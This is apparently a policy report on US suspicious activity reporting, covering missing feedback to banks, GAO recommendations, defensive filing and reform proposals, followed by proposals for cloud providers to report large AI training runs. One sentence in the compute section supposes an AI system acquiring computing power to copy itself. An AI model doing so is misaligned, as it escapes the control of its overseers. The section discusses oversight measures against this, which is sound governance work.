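Banks seldom learn what became of a SAR because, in most cases, nobody in government has recorded it. Investigators rarely note which reports helped them, so FinCEN has little to pass on. Secrecy rules also limit what officials could tell a bank about a live case. Congress ordered better feedback in 2021, but there is little sign that most banks now get it.

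### Where the information stops

Suppose the detective who found the report on the upholsterer uses it to identify the shop's bank, and then subpoenas the account records. Prosecutors may present the records in court, but they probably won't mention the SAR, because prosecutors commonly avoid citing SARs in court filings. When a jury convicts the drug trafficker two years later, the detective's agency records the conviction in its computer system without linking it to the SAR. FinCEN's log shows only that the detective opened the report. The bank knows that it received a subpoena, but has to guess whether its report contributed to a conviction.

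Justice Department officials told GAO in 2022 that their case-tracking systems could not connect a particular report with an arrest or conviction. Officials may review more than 100 BSA reports in one investigation, and only some turn out to be useful. No statute or regulation defines what counts as using a report. Staff could go back through the file at the end of each case, but a case can last years and involve thousands of documents, and the officials thought this would cost too much.

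FinCEN ran into the same problem when it tried to measure the value of BSA reports. For a study it completed in 2020, it asked agencies how the reports had affected their cases and found that the agencies collected this data inconsistently or not at all.

Agencies' priorities are part of the obstacle, since some agencies already keep partial records. IRS-CI records which of its cases began with a report. The Secret Service counted 313 investigations that used BSA reports in 2020 and 275 in 2021. Its officials said they could identify the outcomes of those cases but did not routinely do so.

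### What secrecy prevents

SAR secrecy only partly explains why banks seldom learn what became of a report. It is mainly meant to keep the reported customer from finding out. The bank that filed the report already knows it exists, so feedback would not reveal it to anyone new.

But feedback could reveal the investigation. If the police told the bank that its report on the upholsterer helped them, an employee might warn the customer, or the bank might close the account and make the customer suspicious. Officials who assist a federal prosecution also generally can't disclose what happens before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to indict. Justice Department officials said this restriction limits even what their agencies can record about the use of reports.

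Summary figures avoid most of these problems, and GAO pointed out that the restrictions on disclosing BSA reports do not cover such figures. FinCEN could tell a large bank that investigators had opened 300 of its 10,000 reports, and this would not identify any customer. But at a small bank that files five reports a year, even a total might identify someone.

Banks can also learn from their customers. In September 2026 regulators confirmed that SAR secrecy does not stop a bank from discussing the underlying facts with a customer (Sanneh, 2026, *Agencies clarify banks may contact customers tied to SARs*). The bank could therefore ask the upholsterer where the $87,000 came from, and proof of an inheritance would show that the alert was a false alarm. Asking works better for clearing innocent customers than for confirming guilty ones, who can lie.

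### The duties Congress created

The U.S. Congress (2021) tried to improve feedback through three sections of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020:

- **Section 6201** requires the Attorney General to send the Treasury an annual report on how agencies use BSA data. It must cover how often the data led to steps such as subpoenas and warrants, how long after filing agencies used them, and how far arrests and convictions were related to them.
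- **Section 6203** requires FinCEN to give each financial institution periodic summaries of information on its SARs that proved useful to law enforcement.
- **Section 6206** requires FinCEN to publish information on criminal patterns at least twice a year. This must include typologies, which are descriptions of criminal methods, with data that banks can adapt for their algorithms where appropriate.

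Section 6203 is the only provision that requires FinCEN to give a bank information about its own reports. FinCEN has to do so only "to the extent practicable", and it need not disclose anything that "relates to an ongoing or closed investigation". Almost any SAR that helps law enforcement relates to an investigation, and every investigation is either ongoing or closed, so the exception, read literally, covers nearly everything the duty was meant to provide. GAO summarised the exception more narrowly, as applying to investigations that implicate national security, but the act lists national security as a separate ground. The exception does not forbid FinCEN to share the information, so what banks learn depends a good deal on FinCEN's willingness and resources.

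FinCEN officials told GAO in 2022 that they lacked the resources to give every filer individual feedback. Congress had authorised a domestic liaison office to do some of this work but had appropriated no additional money for it. FinCEN's budget request for fiscal 2026 still listed setting up the office as a task, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN)* (2026). Congress gave FinCEN about $190 million a year from fiscal 2023 to 2025, and about $185 million for 2026.

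The Justice Department's first report under section 6201, in January 2022, contained no new statistics and consisted mainly of 12 agencies' descriptions of how they used BSA reports. The office that wrote it said it had emailed 18 agencies to ask for information. IRS-CI and the Secret Service had relevant figures but never replied. IRS-CI's liaison had left the agency, and Secret Service officials said they knew of no request. The office had made no plans to follow up.

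The second report contained more statistics, but the act requires the department to send these reports only to the Treasury. FinCEN now publishes some figures itself, and says its annual review provides information on the usefulness of BSA reports, consistent with section 6201. But these figures are national totals, so a bank cannot learn from them which of its own reports were useful.

### What came of GAO's recommendations

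GAO made nine recommendations on these and related matters. It has closed the four from 2019 and the two from 2022 as implemented, and the three from 2024 remain open.

| Year | Recommendation | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | FinCEN should consider giving the futures industry steadier membership of its advisory group | Closed | FinCEN renewed the membership of the industry's main self-regulatory body |
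| 2019 | FinCEN should explore giving the National Futures Association direct access to BSA data | Closed | FinCEN explained what a request needed, and the association applied |
| 2019 | FinCEN should review ways to publish summary data on the usefulness of reports | Closed | FinCEN finished its study, and Congress gave the duty to the Justice Department |
| 2019 | FinCEN should review ways for law enforcement to give institutions individual feedback | Closed | FinCEN reviewed its options and planned the liaison office |
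| 2022 | The Justice Department should include the use of BSA reports in its work on better data | Closed | It surveyed its agencies and "may be able to" provide more statistics |
| 2022 | The department should involve its data experts in the annual report | Closed | They began working on it in January 2023 |
| 2024 | FinCEN should regularly publish its full progress on the 2020 act | Open | It revised its web page but has no formal plan |
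| 2024 | FinCEN should make its surveys of law enforcement more reliable | Open | It redesigned the 2025 surveys and requested an analysis of non-response |
| 2024 | The Justice Department should lead work on government-wide data on the outcomes of money laundering investigations | Open | The program that was building the database closed in 2025 |

GAO could close two of the 2019 recommendations even if banks received no more feedback than before, because they asked FinCEN only to review options. GAO closed the one on individual feedback partly because FinCEN planned to create a liaison office, which FinCEN was still planning several years later.

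The open recommendation on surveys is also relevant to FinCEN's claims about the value of BSA data. GAO found that only 2% to 10% of the people surveyed between 2018 and 2022 responded.

The recommendation on outcomes has had the clearest setback. Federal agencies separately track the convictions and forfeitures from their investigations, but nobody combines the figures for the whole government. The Justice Department planned to combine them through the data system of the Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, a multi-agency program. In February 2025 the program's staff were standardising other agencies' data. The program stopped operating in July, and in September the Attorney General signed a reorganisation plan that divided some of its functions between the FBI, the Justice Department's management division and the Department of Homeland Security. GAO's latest update does not name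 anyone who has taken over the database.

If the database had been finished, it would have shown how investigations ended, but investigators would still have had to record which reports contributed to them.

### What missing outcomes do to detection

A bank can improve its monitoring software only if it can tell good alerts from bad ones. Since it rarely knows which customers were criminals, it commonly relies on its analysts' decisions. It counts an alert as a success if it led to a SAR and as a false alarm if an analyst closed it. The bank adjusts its rules accordingly, and a statistical model trained on the same decisions learns to predict what analysts will file. If analysts filed some reports out of caution, the software will flag similar activity as suspicious.

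Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's software produces 1,000 alerts about restaurants that deposit just under $10,000 in cash and another 1,000 about personal accounts that receive many small transfers and send the money abroad.

| Type of alert | Analysts were suspicious | Analysts filed a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 5% | 40% |
| Personal accounts | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on the filings will rate the restaurants as four times as suspicious as the personal accounts, although the analysts thought they were half as suspicious. The high score will give the next analyst who reviews a restaurant another reason to file, and that report will be used to train the next version of the model. The restaurant rule will also look excellent when judged by how many of its alerts lead to a SAR, since the large banks surveyed for 2017 filed only about one for every 25 alerts.

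The opposite error, missing a launderer, is harder to correct. If the software never flags the launderer, or an analyst closes the alert, the customer will look innocent in the bank's data, and the model will learn to treat similar customers as safe. Feedback on SARs cannot reveal this mistake, because the bank filed no SAR. To discover it, the bank would have to learn about convictions of customers it had never reported.

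The 2020 act also required the Treasury to set standards for testing this kind of technology, including machine learning. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign of progress on that rule by March 2026. Testing would still be of limited help if banks could compare their software's results only with their own past filings.

Banks also need enough outcomes to learn from. If a bank files 10,000 SARs a year and IRS-CI opens one case for every 16,400, the bank can expect about 0.6 cases a year, or one every 20 months. In more than half of all years there would be none. If the bank made its reports twice as likely to start a case, it would expect six cases over five years instead of three. But a bank that had changed nothing would have about a 9% chance of six or more, and the improved bank would have about a 14% chance of three or fewer. Neither bank would have enough cases to tell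 which of its rules were working.

Inquiries from investigators are more useful for this purpose because they are more common. At the 4% rate of the median bank in the 2017 survey, the same bank would receive inquiries about 400 reports a year, enough to compare its main rules. It can count them without help from FinCEN. The inquiries reflect what the police are already pursuing, so software trained on them might neglect new crimes. But they come from someone other than the bank's cautious analysts.

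### Reports, samples and typologies

FinCEN gives some feedback on individual reports through its annual awards. According to GAO, it sends letters to the institutions whose reports contributed to cases nominated for an award. But agencies nominate only successful cases, so a bank cannot learn from the letters which of its reports were not needed.

Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*, a 2013 proposal, argued that banks needed only an overall idea of how often their reports helped, not a score for every report. Sharing an overall figure would be less sensitive but hardly less work, because under the proposal investigators would still have to record each SAR they used. And if a bank learned only that 20% of its reports had helped, it would not know which reports to stop filing.

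Grading a sample would take less work. If experienced investigators graded 400 of a bank's 10,000 reports, chosen at random, their result would be accurate to within about five percentage points. If they graded 100 reports from each of the bank's four main categories, the figure for each category would be accurate to within about ten points, which is enough to identify a very weak category.

FinCEN could probably grade a sample of reports from each of the largest filers. In 2019 fewer than 243 institutions sent 81% of all SARs. Grading 400 reports a year from each would mean reading about 97,000. At ten minutes a report, that would take about nine full-time staff, or 27 at half an hour each. FinCEN is right that it cannot meet every filer individually, but it could still grade samples. The main weakness is that a grade is only an opinion, and a grader might have dismissed the report on the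 upholsterer a few months before the detective needed it.

Typologies take even less work to share, because one document can reach every bank. By March 2026 FinCEN had published more than a dozen trend analyses, an average of two a year. It also discusses current threats with selected firms at events called the FinCEN Exchange, and in March 2025 the IRS announced a program, CI-FIRST, to improve how IRS-CI shares information with financial institutions. This kind of feedback can alert a bank to a crime it was not looking for. In October 2026, for instance, the Treasury said that reports from financial institutions had helped identify about $270 million in federal student aid linked to suspicious activity, according to *Bank reports help FinCEN identify $270M in possible student aid schemes* (Appel, 2026).

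However, FinCEN bases its trend analyses on the reports that firms file, so it may repeat their mistakes. *Fincen data shows how banks spot human smuggling* (Pape, 2026) covers one such analysis, which can show what firms regard as signs of smuggling but not how often they are right. If many banks report a harmless pattern out of caution, it will look common in the data, and a bulletin describing it may prompt more reports of the same kind. Typologies drawn from convictions would avoid much of this problem but would appear later.

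### Feedback in other countries

A 2015 European Union directive requires that firms receive timely feedback, where practicable, on the effectiveness of their reports and the follow-up to them. Directive 2024/1640, which member states must generally put into national law by July 2027, requires FIUs to give feedback at least once a year, to individual firms or groups of them, on matters such as the quality of the information and how well firms describe their suspicions. An FIU can judge these by reading the reports, without waiting for the police to record an outcome. But a bank could then receive good feedback for a clear, prompt report on an innocent customer.

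Some of the best evidence that feedback improves reports comes from Britain, where the FIU cut back on it. British officials told GAO that they had moved staff from outreach to processing because of the high number of SARs, and that the quality of reports then fell. In 2018 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, concluded that the lack of feedback seemed to have severely damaged the relevance and value of British SARs. Neither judgement rests on a controlled comparison, and the growing number of reports may itself have lowered their quality.

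Australia's Fintel Alliance goes further by having analysts from banks and government work side by side. The alliance reported that a project on child exploitation, begun in 2017, greatly increased reporting of it and led directly to arrests and the rescue of children. It gave part of the credit to guidance for firms on what to look for. This is the alliance's own assessment, but rescues are much stronger evidence than a rise in reports alone.

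Such close cooperation is harder in the United States, which has thousands of banks, while Canada has 82 under federal regulation. FinCEN also receives more reports per employee. It received about 8,800 SARs per employee in fiscal 2020, compared with about 1,090 at the Canadian FIU and 650 at the Australian one in 2019–20, although staff at those two agencies also inspect firms. But FinCEN could cover a large share of reports by working closely with the few large filers that send so many of them.

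## What would reduce low-value reports?

Better feedback could show banks which reports are useless, but a bank that fears a penalty may keep filing them. Most other remedies change what a bank gains or loses by filing. Regulators can make it easier or safer not to report, Congress can exempt small transactions, and a government could charge for each report. The Netherlands instead accepts many reports and has its FIU filter them before they reach the police. AI that drafts SARs is making them cheaper to file, which works against several of these remedies.

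### Permission not to file

In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators issued guidance that banks do not have to report deposits merely because they are close to $10,000, conduct a special review of a customer after each SAR, or record why they decided not to file. The guidance should prevent some reports that even the banks considered pointless.

Firms ticked the box for structuring on 1.32 million reports in fiscal 2023. If Butler is right that follow-ups make up about 15% of filings, firms sent roughly 720,000 follow-ups in fiscal 2025. Many reports in both groups are justified, and some follow-ups also concern structuring. If firms dropped a quarter of each group, total filings would fall by at most 510,000, or about 11%.

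The guidance may achieve less than that, because it leaves the law unchanged. FinCEN still expects banks to have systems that detect structuring, and a bank must still report continuing activity that its ordinary monitoring finds suspicious. KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting* noted that the regulators had not yet updated the examiners' manual to match. Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements* still called it "a prudent practice" to document a decision not to file. This is sensible for a single bank, since a written reason is useful if an examiner later asks about a missed launderer. But if most banks do it, not filing will remain almost as much work as before.

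It is too early to measure the effect. Reports of structuring rose by 18% in 2025, but the guidance appeared on October 9, so it could have influenced only the last 12 weeks of the year.

Dropping the records also has a drawback, because written reasons for closing alerts would help a bank improve its software. With fewer follow-up reports, a detective who found the first report on the upholsterer might not know that the cash deposits had continued.

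### Milder punishment for isolated mistakes

A bank would have less reason to file defensively if it did not expect a penalty for an occasional missed report. On April 10, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that distinguishes establishing an anti-money-laundering program from maintaining it. To establish one, a firm must assess its risks, design controls for them, train its staff, arrange independent tests and put someone in charge. To maintain it, the firm must carry out the program "in all material respects".

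Under the proposal, once a bank has a sound program, FinCEN and the bank regulators would take significant action only over "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. The proposal does not limit action against a bank that fails to establish a proper program or lets its program go out of date. For example, if a bank's own tests show that a new type of customer is high-risk and it keeps treating those customers as low-risk, FinCEN would not consider its controls reasonably designed. A regulator using authority delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before taking significant supervisory action, and consider FinCEN's views.

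In Takáts's crying-wolf model, this would lower the expected fine for a missed report. In the earlier example, fines between 620 and 6,724 produced useful reports, so a fine of 8,000 was too high. If the government excused half of the missed reports it discovered, that fine would have the same effect as one of 4,000, and the bank would report only high signals. If it excused 95% of them, the effective fine would be 400, and the bank would no longer find monitoring worthwhile.

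FinCEN's distinction could avoid that second outcome. In the model, the government has to rely on fines for missed reports, but real examiners can inspect a bank's software, staffing and case files. If they reliably punish a bank that does not look for launderers, they can be lenient with one that looks carefully and misses some. A bank could still design a good program on paper and then understaff it. FinCEN says it will not accept such "paper programs" and that examiners will check whether banks put their resources where their plans say they will.

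The evidence on leniency is mixed. In Italy, the inspections that led to reprimands or sanctions produced most of the additional reports, including high-scoring ones, so milder enforcement might also reduce the number of good reports. In the United States, FinCEN's director was already describing its enforcement in similar terms in a 2014 speech, and filings have since almost tripled. A binding rule that also covers the bank regulators should influence banks more than a speech, but they will probably wait to see how examiners behave.

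The protection would also have gaps. The higher bar for enforcement applies to banks, not to money services businesses or securities firms such as Canaccord and UBS. It also would not bind state regulators or federal prosecutors, who brought the criminal case against TD Bank.

### Can officials judge banks by how useful their reports are?

FinCEN also wants programs to produce more useful reports. Its fact sheet on the 2026 proposal says the changes would focus programs on giving law enforcement "the most highly useful information about the most serious threats". In 2020, FinCEN considered going further by making a high degree of usefulness part of the definition of an effective program. The 2026 proposal instead defines a program as effective if the firm establishes and maintains it as the rule requires.

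The narrower definition is wise, because a bank cannot control whether a report is useful. The report on the upholsterer helped a detective only because a drug case in another state happened to involve the same trading company. An equally careful report on a different shop might never match anyone's search. Most banks can expect their reports to start less than one IRS-CI case a year, so a ranking of banks by cases started would depend mostly on luck.

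Rewarding banks for reports that investigators use could also lead them to favor reports on customers the police already know about. A bank that receives a subpoena for a customer's records knows that the police are interested in that customer. If it then files a SAR on the customer, investigators are likely to read it, although it may add little to the subpoenaed records. A report on someone unknown to the police is less likely to be read but could be far more valuable. Officials would do better to assess what the bank knew when it filed and how clearly it explained its suspicion.

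### Where the proposal stands

The rule was still a proposal on October 26, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The comment period had closed on June 9, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, issued its matching proposal on July 7. On October 23, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) described a continuing debate about whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or weaker. As far as the published record shows, banks still had no final rule to rely on going into December 2026.

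### Higher dollar thresholds

Congress could exempt small transactions altogether. Representative Barry Loudermilk, a Republican, introduced a bill to do this in March 2025, now the U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). It would give the Treasury and other agencies 180 days to change their rules as follows, and require them to adjust the new thresholds for inflation every five years.

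| Report | Current threshold | Threshold under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| CTR | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| SAR, banks and most other firms | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| SAR, money services businesses | $2,000 | $3,000 |

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 30 to 24, according to wtfvote.us' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, and reported it to the full House on March 19, 2026. The American Bankers Association and 52 state associations support a similar Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, state associations support bills to raise BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). Senator Mike Rounds, who backs the Senate bill, argued in a statement from the Senate Banking Committee (2025) that banks should invest in "tools that stop crime, not outdated compliance exercises".

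Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. The Treasury could change the SAR minimums without Congress because they are set in regulations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

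The new SAR minimums would probably have a modest effect. Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so a $10,000 minimum would only restore the original one in real terms. Banks must add related transactions together, which puts many cases above both the old and new minimums. They may also still report smaller sums voluntarily, and a bank that files out of fear might keep doing so. The median amount in money services businesses' reports on suspected human smuggling was $3,560, so a $3,000 minimum would exempt fewer than half of those reports. The exempted reports could include some of the most important ones, since smugglers and terrorists sometimes need only small sums.

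Raising the CTR threshold could reduce the number of SARs more than raising the SAR minimum would, because many SARs concern structuring. With a $30,000 threshold, a restaurant that regularly deposits $9,000 would no longer appear to be avoiding a CTR.

For the same reason, the police would lose some of the structuring leads that officials described to GAO. Under the new threshold, the upholsterer could have deposited the $87,000 in three visits of $29,000 on separate days instead of ten smaller ones. The bank might still notice, because the sums are far above the shop's usual takings, but it would have fewer signs to go on. A business with larger takings could hide the same sum more easily.

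FinCEN already varies the CTR threshold by place. Morrison Foerster reports that in September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order requiring money services businesses in certain areas near the southwest border to file CTRs on cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. FinCEN dropped the counties in Arizona and California from the order and narrowed it in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular zip codes. A high national threshold with lower ones in a few high-risk places might preserve many of the useful reports, although criminals could travel to avoid the stricter areas.

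Bessent is also considering thresholds that depend on how long a bank has known the customer. This would help community banks, many of whose customers have been with them for decades. But a long relationship is most useful when the bank compares new activity with old. The upholsterer's deposits looked suspicious because the bank knew the shop's usual takings. A higher threshold for established customers could exempt the cases the bank knows most about.

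### A price on each report

Takáts's fee would discourage needless reports on large transactions as well as small ones. No country appears to charge banks for each report, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. Britain charges larger regulated firms an economic crime levy that helps pay for its reporting system, but the levy depends on a firm's revenue, not on how many reports it files.

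Politics probably explains much of the reluctance to charge a fee. Charging banks for reports that the law requires them to file would seem strange. Congress has told FinCEN to take into account that firms already spend their own money on compliance for a public benefit, and the current administration wants to reduce those costs. A fee would raise them unless the government returned the money.

Returning the fees to banks need not weaken the incentive to file fewer reports, as long as each bank's share depends on its size and not on its own filings. Suppose that a bank files 10,000 reports a year at $100 each, paying $1 million, and gets $800,000 back from the common fund. If it files 2,000 fewer reports, it pays $800,000, still gets $800,000 back, and breaks even. The government could instead keep the money to improve the system. A fee of only $40 would raise about $192 million a year at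 the current number of SARs, slightly more than FinCEN's entire budget for 2026, and could easily pay for experts to grade samples of banks' reports.

The main danger is that the fee would deter reports that matter. The bank in Takáts's model knows how likely it is to be fined, but real banks can only guess. A small credit union might not pay to report a customer it had serious but uncertain doubts about. A money transmitter that earns a few dollars on each transfer might refuse whole groups of customers to avoid the fees. If a bank did not report a terrorist because it wanted to save $100, prosecutors would also find that hard to explain. The government could reduce these risks by exempting small firms and reports on the most serious crimes, but banks might then tick "terrorist financing" on other reports to avoid the fee.

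Each report already takes up bank staff time, and the 170 pages of instructions that Hurley complained about add to it. The long form therefore discourages needless filing, as a fee would, but it wastes work, whereas a fee transfers money that somebody else can use. The House bill would have the Treasury review the forms and consider how to automate them. Automation would save banks a good deal of work, but if nothing else changed, it would also encourage defensive filing.

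### A filter between bank and police

Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions to the FIU, either under fixed criteria, such as the size of a cash transaction, or because they have reason to suspect money laundering or terrorist financing. The FIU looks for further evidence before it declares a transaction suspicious, and only the suspicious ones go to the police. It also compares the reports with the names of people already under investigation, so a report that means little on its own can still reach a detective who needs it.

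Unger and van Waarden, who judged Dutch reports better than American ones, argued in 2009 that the Dutch had avoided the crying-wolf problem. They wrote that the number of Dutch reports had fallen as their quality improved, while most of Europe had followed the American pattern. They attributed much of the Dutch success to supervisors' cooperative style.

Later Dutch totals do not fit this account well. The Dutch FIU received about 540,000 reports of unusual transactions in 2019 and about 1.9 million in 2022. The 2022 figure is about 108 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with about 75 in the United States that year for SARs and CTRs combined. The two countries count different things, but the number of Dutch reports has clearly not stayed low.

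Some of the increase may come from reports under the fixed criteria, which require no suspicion, and from crypto firms, which had to start reporting in 2020. It therefore does not prove that Dutch banks began to report excessively. However, the cooperative approach that Unger and van Waarden praised had also changed. Dutch prosecutors reached settlements of €775 million with ING in 2018 and €480 million with ABN AMRO in 2021, both over failures to prevent money laundering. Penalties of that size give Dutch banks much the same reason for caution as American banks have. Measuring how much this affected their filing would require separate figures for reports based on the firm's own suspicion.

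The filter spares the police from reading weak reports, but it doesn't stop firms from filing them. It has kept the number of reports that reach the police fairly stable. The FIU declared about 104,000 transactions suspicious in 2020 and about 92,000 in 2022, even though it received more than two and a half times as many in 2022. The share declared suspicious therefore fell from about 14% to 5%. The additional reports may have been mostly worthless. But the share would also have fallen if the FIU could handle only about 100,000 a year, in which case some good reports may have gone unexamined.

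The United States would need many more analysts to copy the Dutch system. At ten minutes a report, reading 4.8 million SARs would take about 445 full-time staff, well above the roughly 300 people that FinCEN seems to have employed in fiscal 2020. Software could do the first sort, but investigators at hundreds of agencies would lose direct access to the reports it filtered out. FinCEN could avoid most of that loss by ranking reports for investigators seeking new leads and leaving the whole archive open to those who already have a name to search. But this would protect innocent customers' privacy less than the Dutch system, in which the police do not see most reports.

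### Reports drafted by AI

A language model can turn a bank's case notes into a SAR narrative in minutes, a task that has often taken a compliance officer an hour or more. Two Republicans, including House Financial Services Committee chairman French Hill, urged FinCEN in a June 2026 letter to let firms use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programs (Ripon Advance, *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*, 2026).

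Cheaper drafting with AI could cancel out the effect of the October 2025 guidance. In the worked example, removing the need to record a decision not to file raises the highest fine that still produces useful reports from 3,362 to 6,724. If AI then cuts the cost of a report from 1 to 0.2, that limit falls to about 1,345, which is lower than before the guidance. A government that left its fines unchanged could receive many more defensive reports, even though it had made not filing easier.

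AI could also reduce the number of reports. Banks close most alerts without filing, and a system that quickly traces an unusual deposit to a house sale or an inheritance could clear customers whom a hurried analyst would have reported. This depends on whether the bank is willing to rely on the explanation. If it still fears criticism from an examiner, it may use the same system to write a report instead.

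The available figures do not yet show a surge caused by AI. The full count of SARs grew much more slowly in fiscal 2025 than between 2019 and fiscal 2022, before banks could use current language models to draft reports. The 8% rise in original reports in calendar 2025 is more suggestive of one, because structuring and money laundering reports increased while several kinds of fraud report declined. Easier filing might produce this mix, since a fraud report often starts with a victim's complaint, whereas a structuring report usually starts with a pattern flagged by software. But better detection would produce the same mix, and the totals do not separate banks that use AI from those that do not. A full-year total for 2026 is not yet available.

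Banks will probably file more defensive reports as drafting becomes cheaper, unless regulators also reduce the penalty that banks expect for a missed report. Weak reports may also become harder to spot, because a language model can write a fluent narrative about a customer whom nobody seriously suspects, whereas a rushed analyst's weak report often looks weak. FinCEN could require banks to state how strong their suspicion is and what innocent explanations they considered, though a cautious bank might exaggerate its suspicion.

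Investigators can use AI too. If software could reliably read and rank every SAR, the crying-wolf problem would be less severe for the police, because extra reports would waste much less of their time. But innocent customers' names would still enter a database that hundreds of agencies can search.

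## What reports on suspicious AI training runs have been proposed?

Researchers and the US government have proposed that companies renting out AI chips report certain customers or training runs, much as banks report suspicious customers. The Commerce Department drafted such a rule in 2024 but seems never to have finished it. Most proposals since then would have AI developers report on themselves.

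### How large is a training run, and who can tell?

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In a training run, chips repeatedly compare the model's output with examples and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

A developer can estimate this total from the model and its data. A language model needs roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would therefore need

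6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

Several American laws and proposals use 10²⁶ as their threshold.

A compute provider, which rents out chips and data centers, can estimate the total operations used in a training run from its bills. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that providers charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. Suppose a customer rents 25,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The provider would bill the customer for about 69 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

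The conversion is inexact. If each chip could in theory perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same bill could correspond to any total up to 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The total also depends on the number format. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that older chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while Nvidia's Rubin chips handle 8-bit numbers 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. A provider that knows only the chip-hours could therefore misjudge the size of a run by a factor of several.

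Besides the bill, providers can see how many chips a customer has, of what type and how they are networked, and they collect basic technical data on how the hardware is used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Governing Through the Cloud* that this is probably enough to develop methods for telling a large training run from inference (running a finished model). A bank can usually see who paid whom, but a cloud provider, they add, cannot currently verify what data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has tested the model for dangers, without access to the customer's code and data. Some providers sell "confidential computing" services that prevent even the provider from looking at the data.

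### Reporting customers who match a profile

Egan and Heim borrowed their scheme from the know-your-customer (KYC) duties of banks. A customer whose use of AI chips approaches a set number of operations would first have to prove its identity, name its owners and directors, and explain in general terms what it wants the computing power for. The provider would then check whether the customer matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government and, if so, report the customer to the Commerce Department.

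They suggested several factors for the profile:

- The customer is on a US sanctions or export-control list.
- It has strong links to a "country of concern", through its owners, its directors, its internet addresses or large transfers of data.
- The source of its money is unclear.
- It asks for much more computing power than developers typically use for the most advanced models.

The provider would also watch for changes, such as usage that looked like training from a customer that had said it would run a finished model.

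The Treasury deliberately left "suspicious" undefined for banks, but Egan and Heim would have the government write a list of risk factors. Providers could apply much of the list mechanically, though they would still have to decide what counts as a strong link or an unclear source of money. A fixed list should make the reporting duty more predictable, but providers would have less reason to report something odd that was not on it.

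Egan and Heim wanted to set the initial threshold at about the size of the training runs behind GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models, and only customers who could afford to comply. It would not have covered small specialised models, including some that already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They argued that covering every model would produce too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry.

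They expected some customers to imitate structuring by dividing a large project into smaller ones. Their main remedy was for providers to share information, since no single provider would see all of a project spread over several. American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors, so they asked the government to clarify what the law allows.

The scheme might also help if an AI system tried to acquire computing power for itself, for instance to make copies of itself. Egan and Heim noted that a provider could help prevent this by verifying its customers' legal identities.

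### Providers as record keepers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers, besides reporting, help protect AI systems from theft, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify what customers told the government, and cut off customers who broke the rules. They treated reporting separately, as a duty that depends on what the law requires providers to pass on.

If a provider only keeps records, the government has to ask about a customer before it learns anything, whereas a provider that must report can alert the government to a customer it has never heard of. Providers could also verify what developers tell the government. If a developer said that a run had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider could check the claim against its own figures without judging whether the customer was suspicious.

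Heim and colleagues also addressed the fact that some of the largest customers are part of the provider, a problem banks rarely face on the same scale. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centers. Under the proposal, a company could not escape oversight by calling a training run internal use. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and an outside provider's information is valuable largely because the provider is independent.

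### The Commerce Department's 2024 rule

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department, through Executive Order 14110, to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large AI models. The department's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, published in January 2024, would have required American providers of "infrastructure as a service" (computing power that customers can use for their own software) to verify the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs.

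According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, the proposed reporting duty covered any transaction for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber activity. The Commerce Department would define the technical conditions for such a model separately. Until it did, the executive order set a default threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster of chips.

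A provider had to report when it had "knowledge" of such a transaction. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that this included awareness of a high probability, which the government could infer if a provider had deliberately avoided finding out. This is a higher standard than the one for banks, which must also report when they only have "reason to suspect". But the words "could result" made the standard easier to meet, because a provider might know for certain that a customer had rented enough chips for a large run without knowing whether it would ever train a model.

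The report would identify the customer and give its address, contact details, means of payment and internet addresses. It would estimate the number of operations in the run, give the expected start and finish dates, and describe the chips, training practices and security measures.

**Deadline.** The provider would have 15 calendar days to file a report, counted from the transaction or from learning of it. A bank usually has 30 days from when it finds grounds for suspicion. Foreign resellers would send their reports to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would pass them on within 30 days of the transaction.

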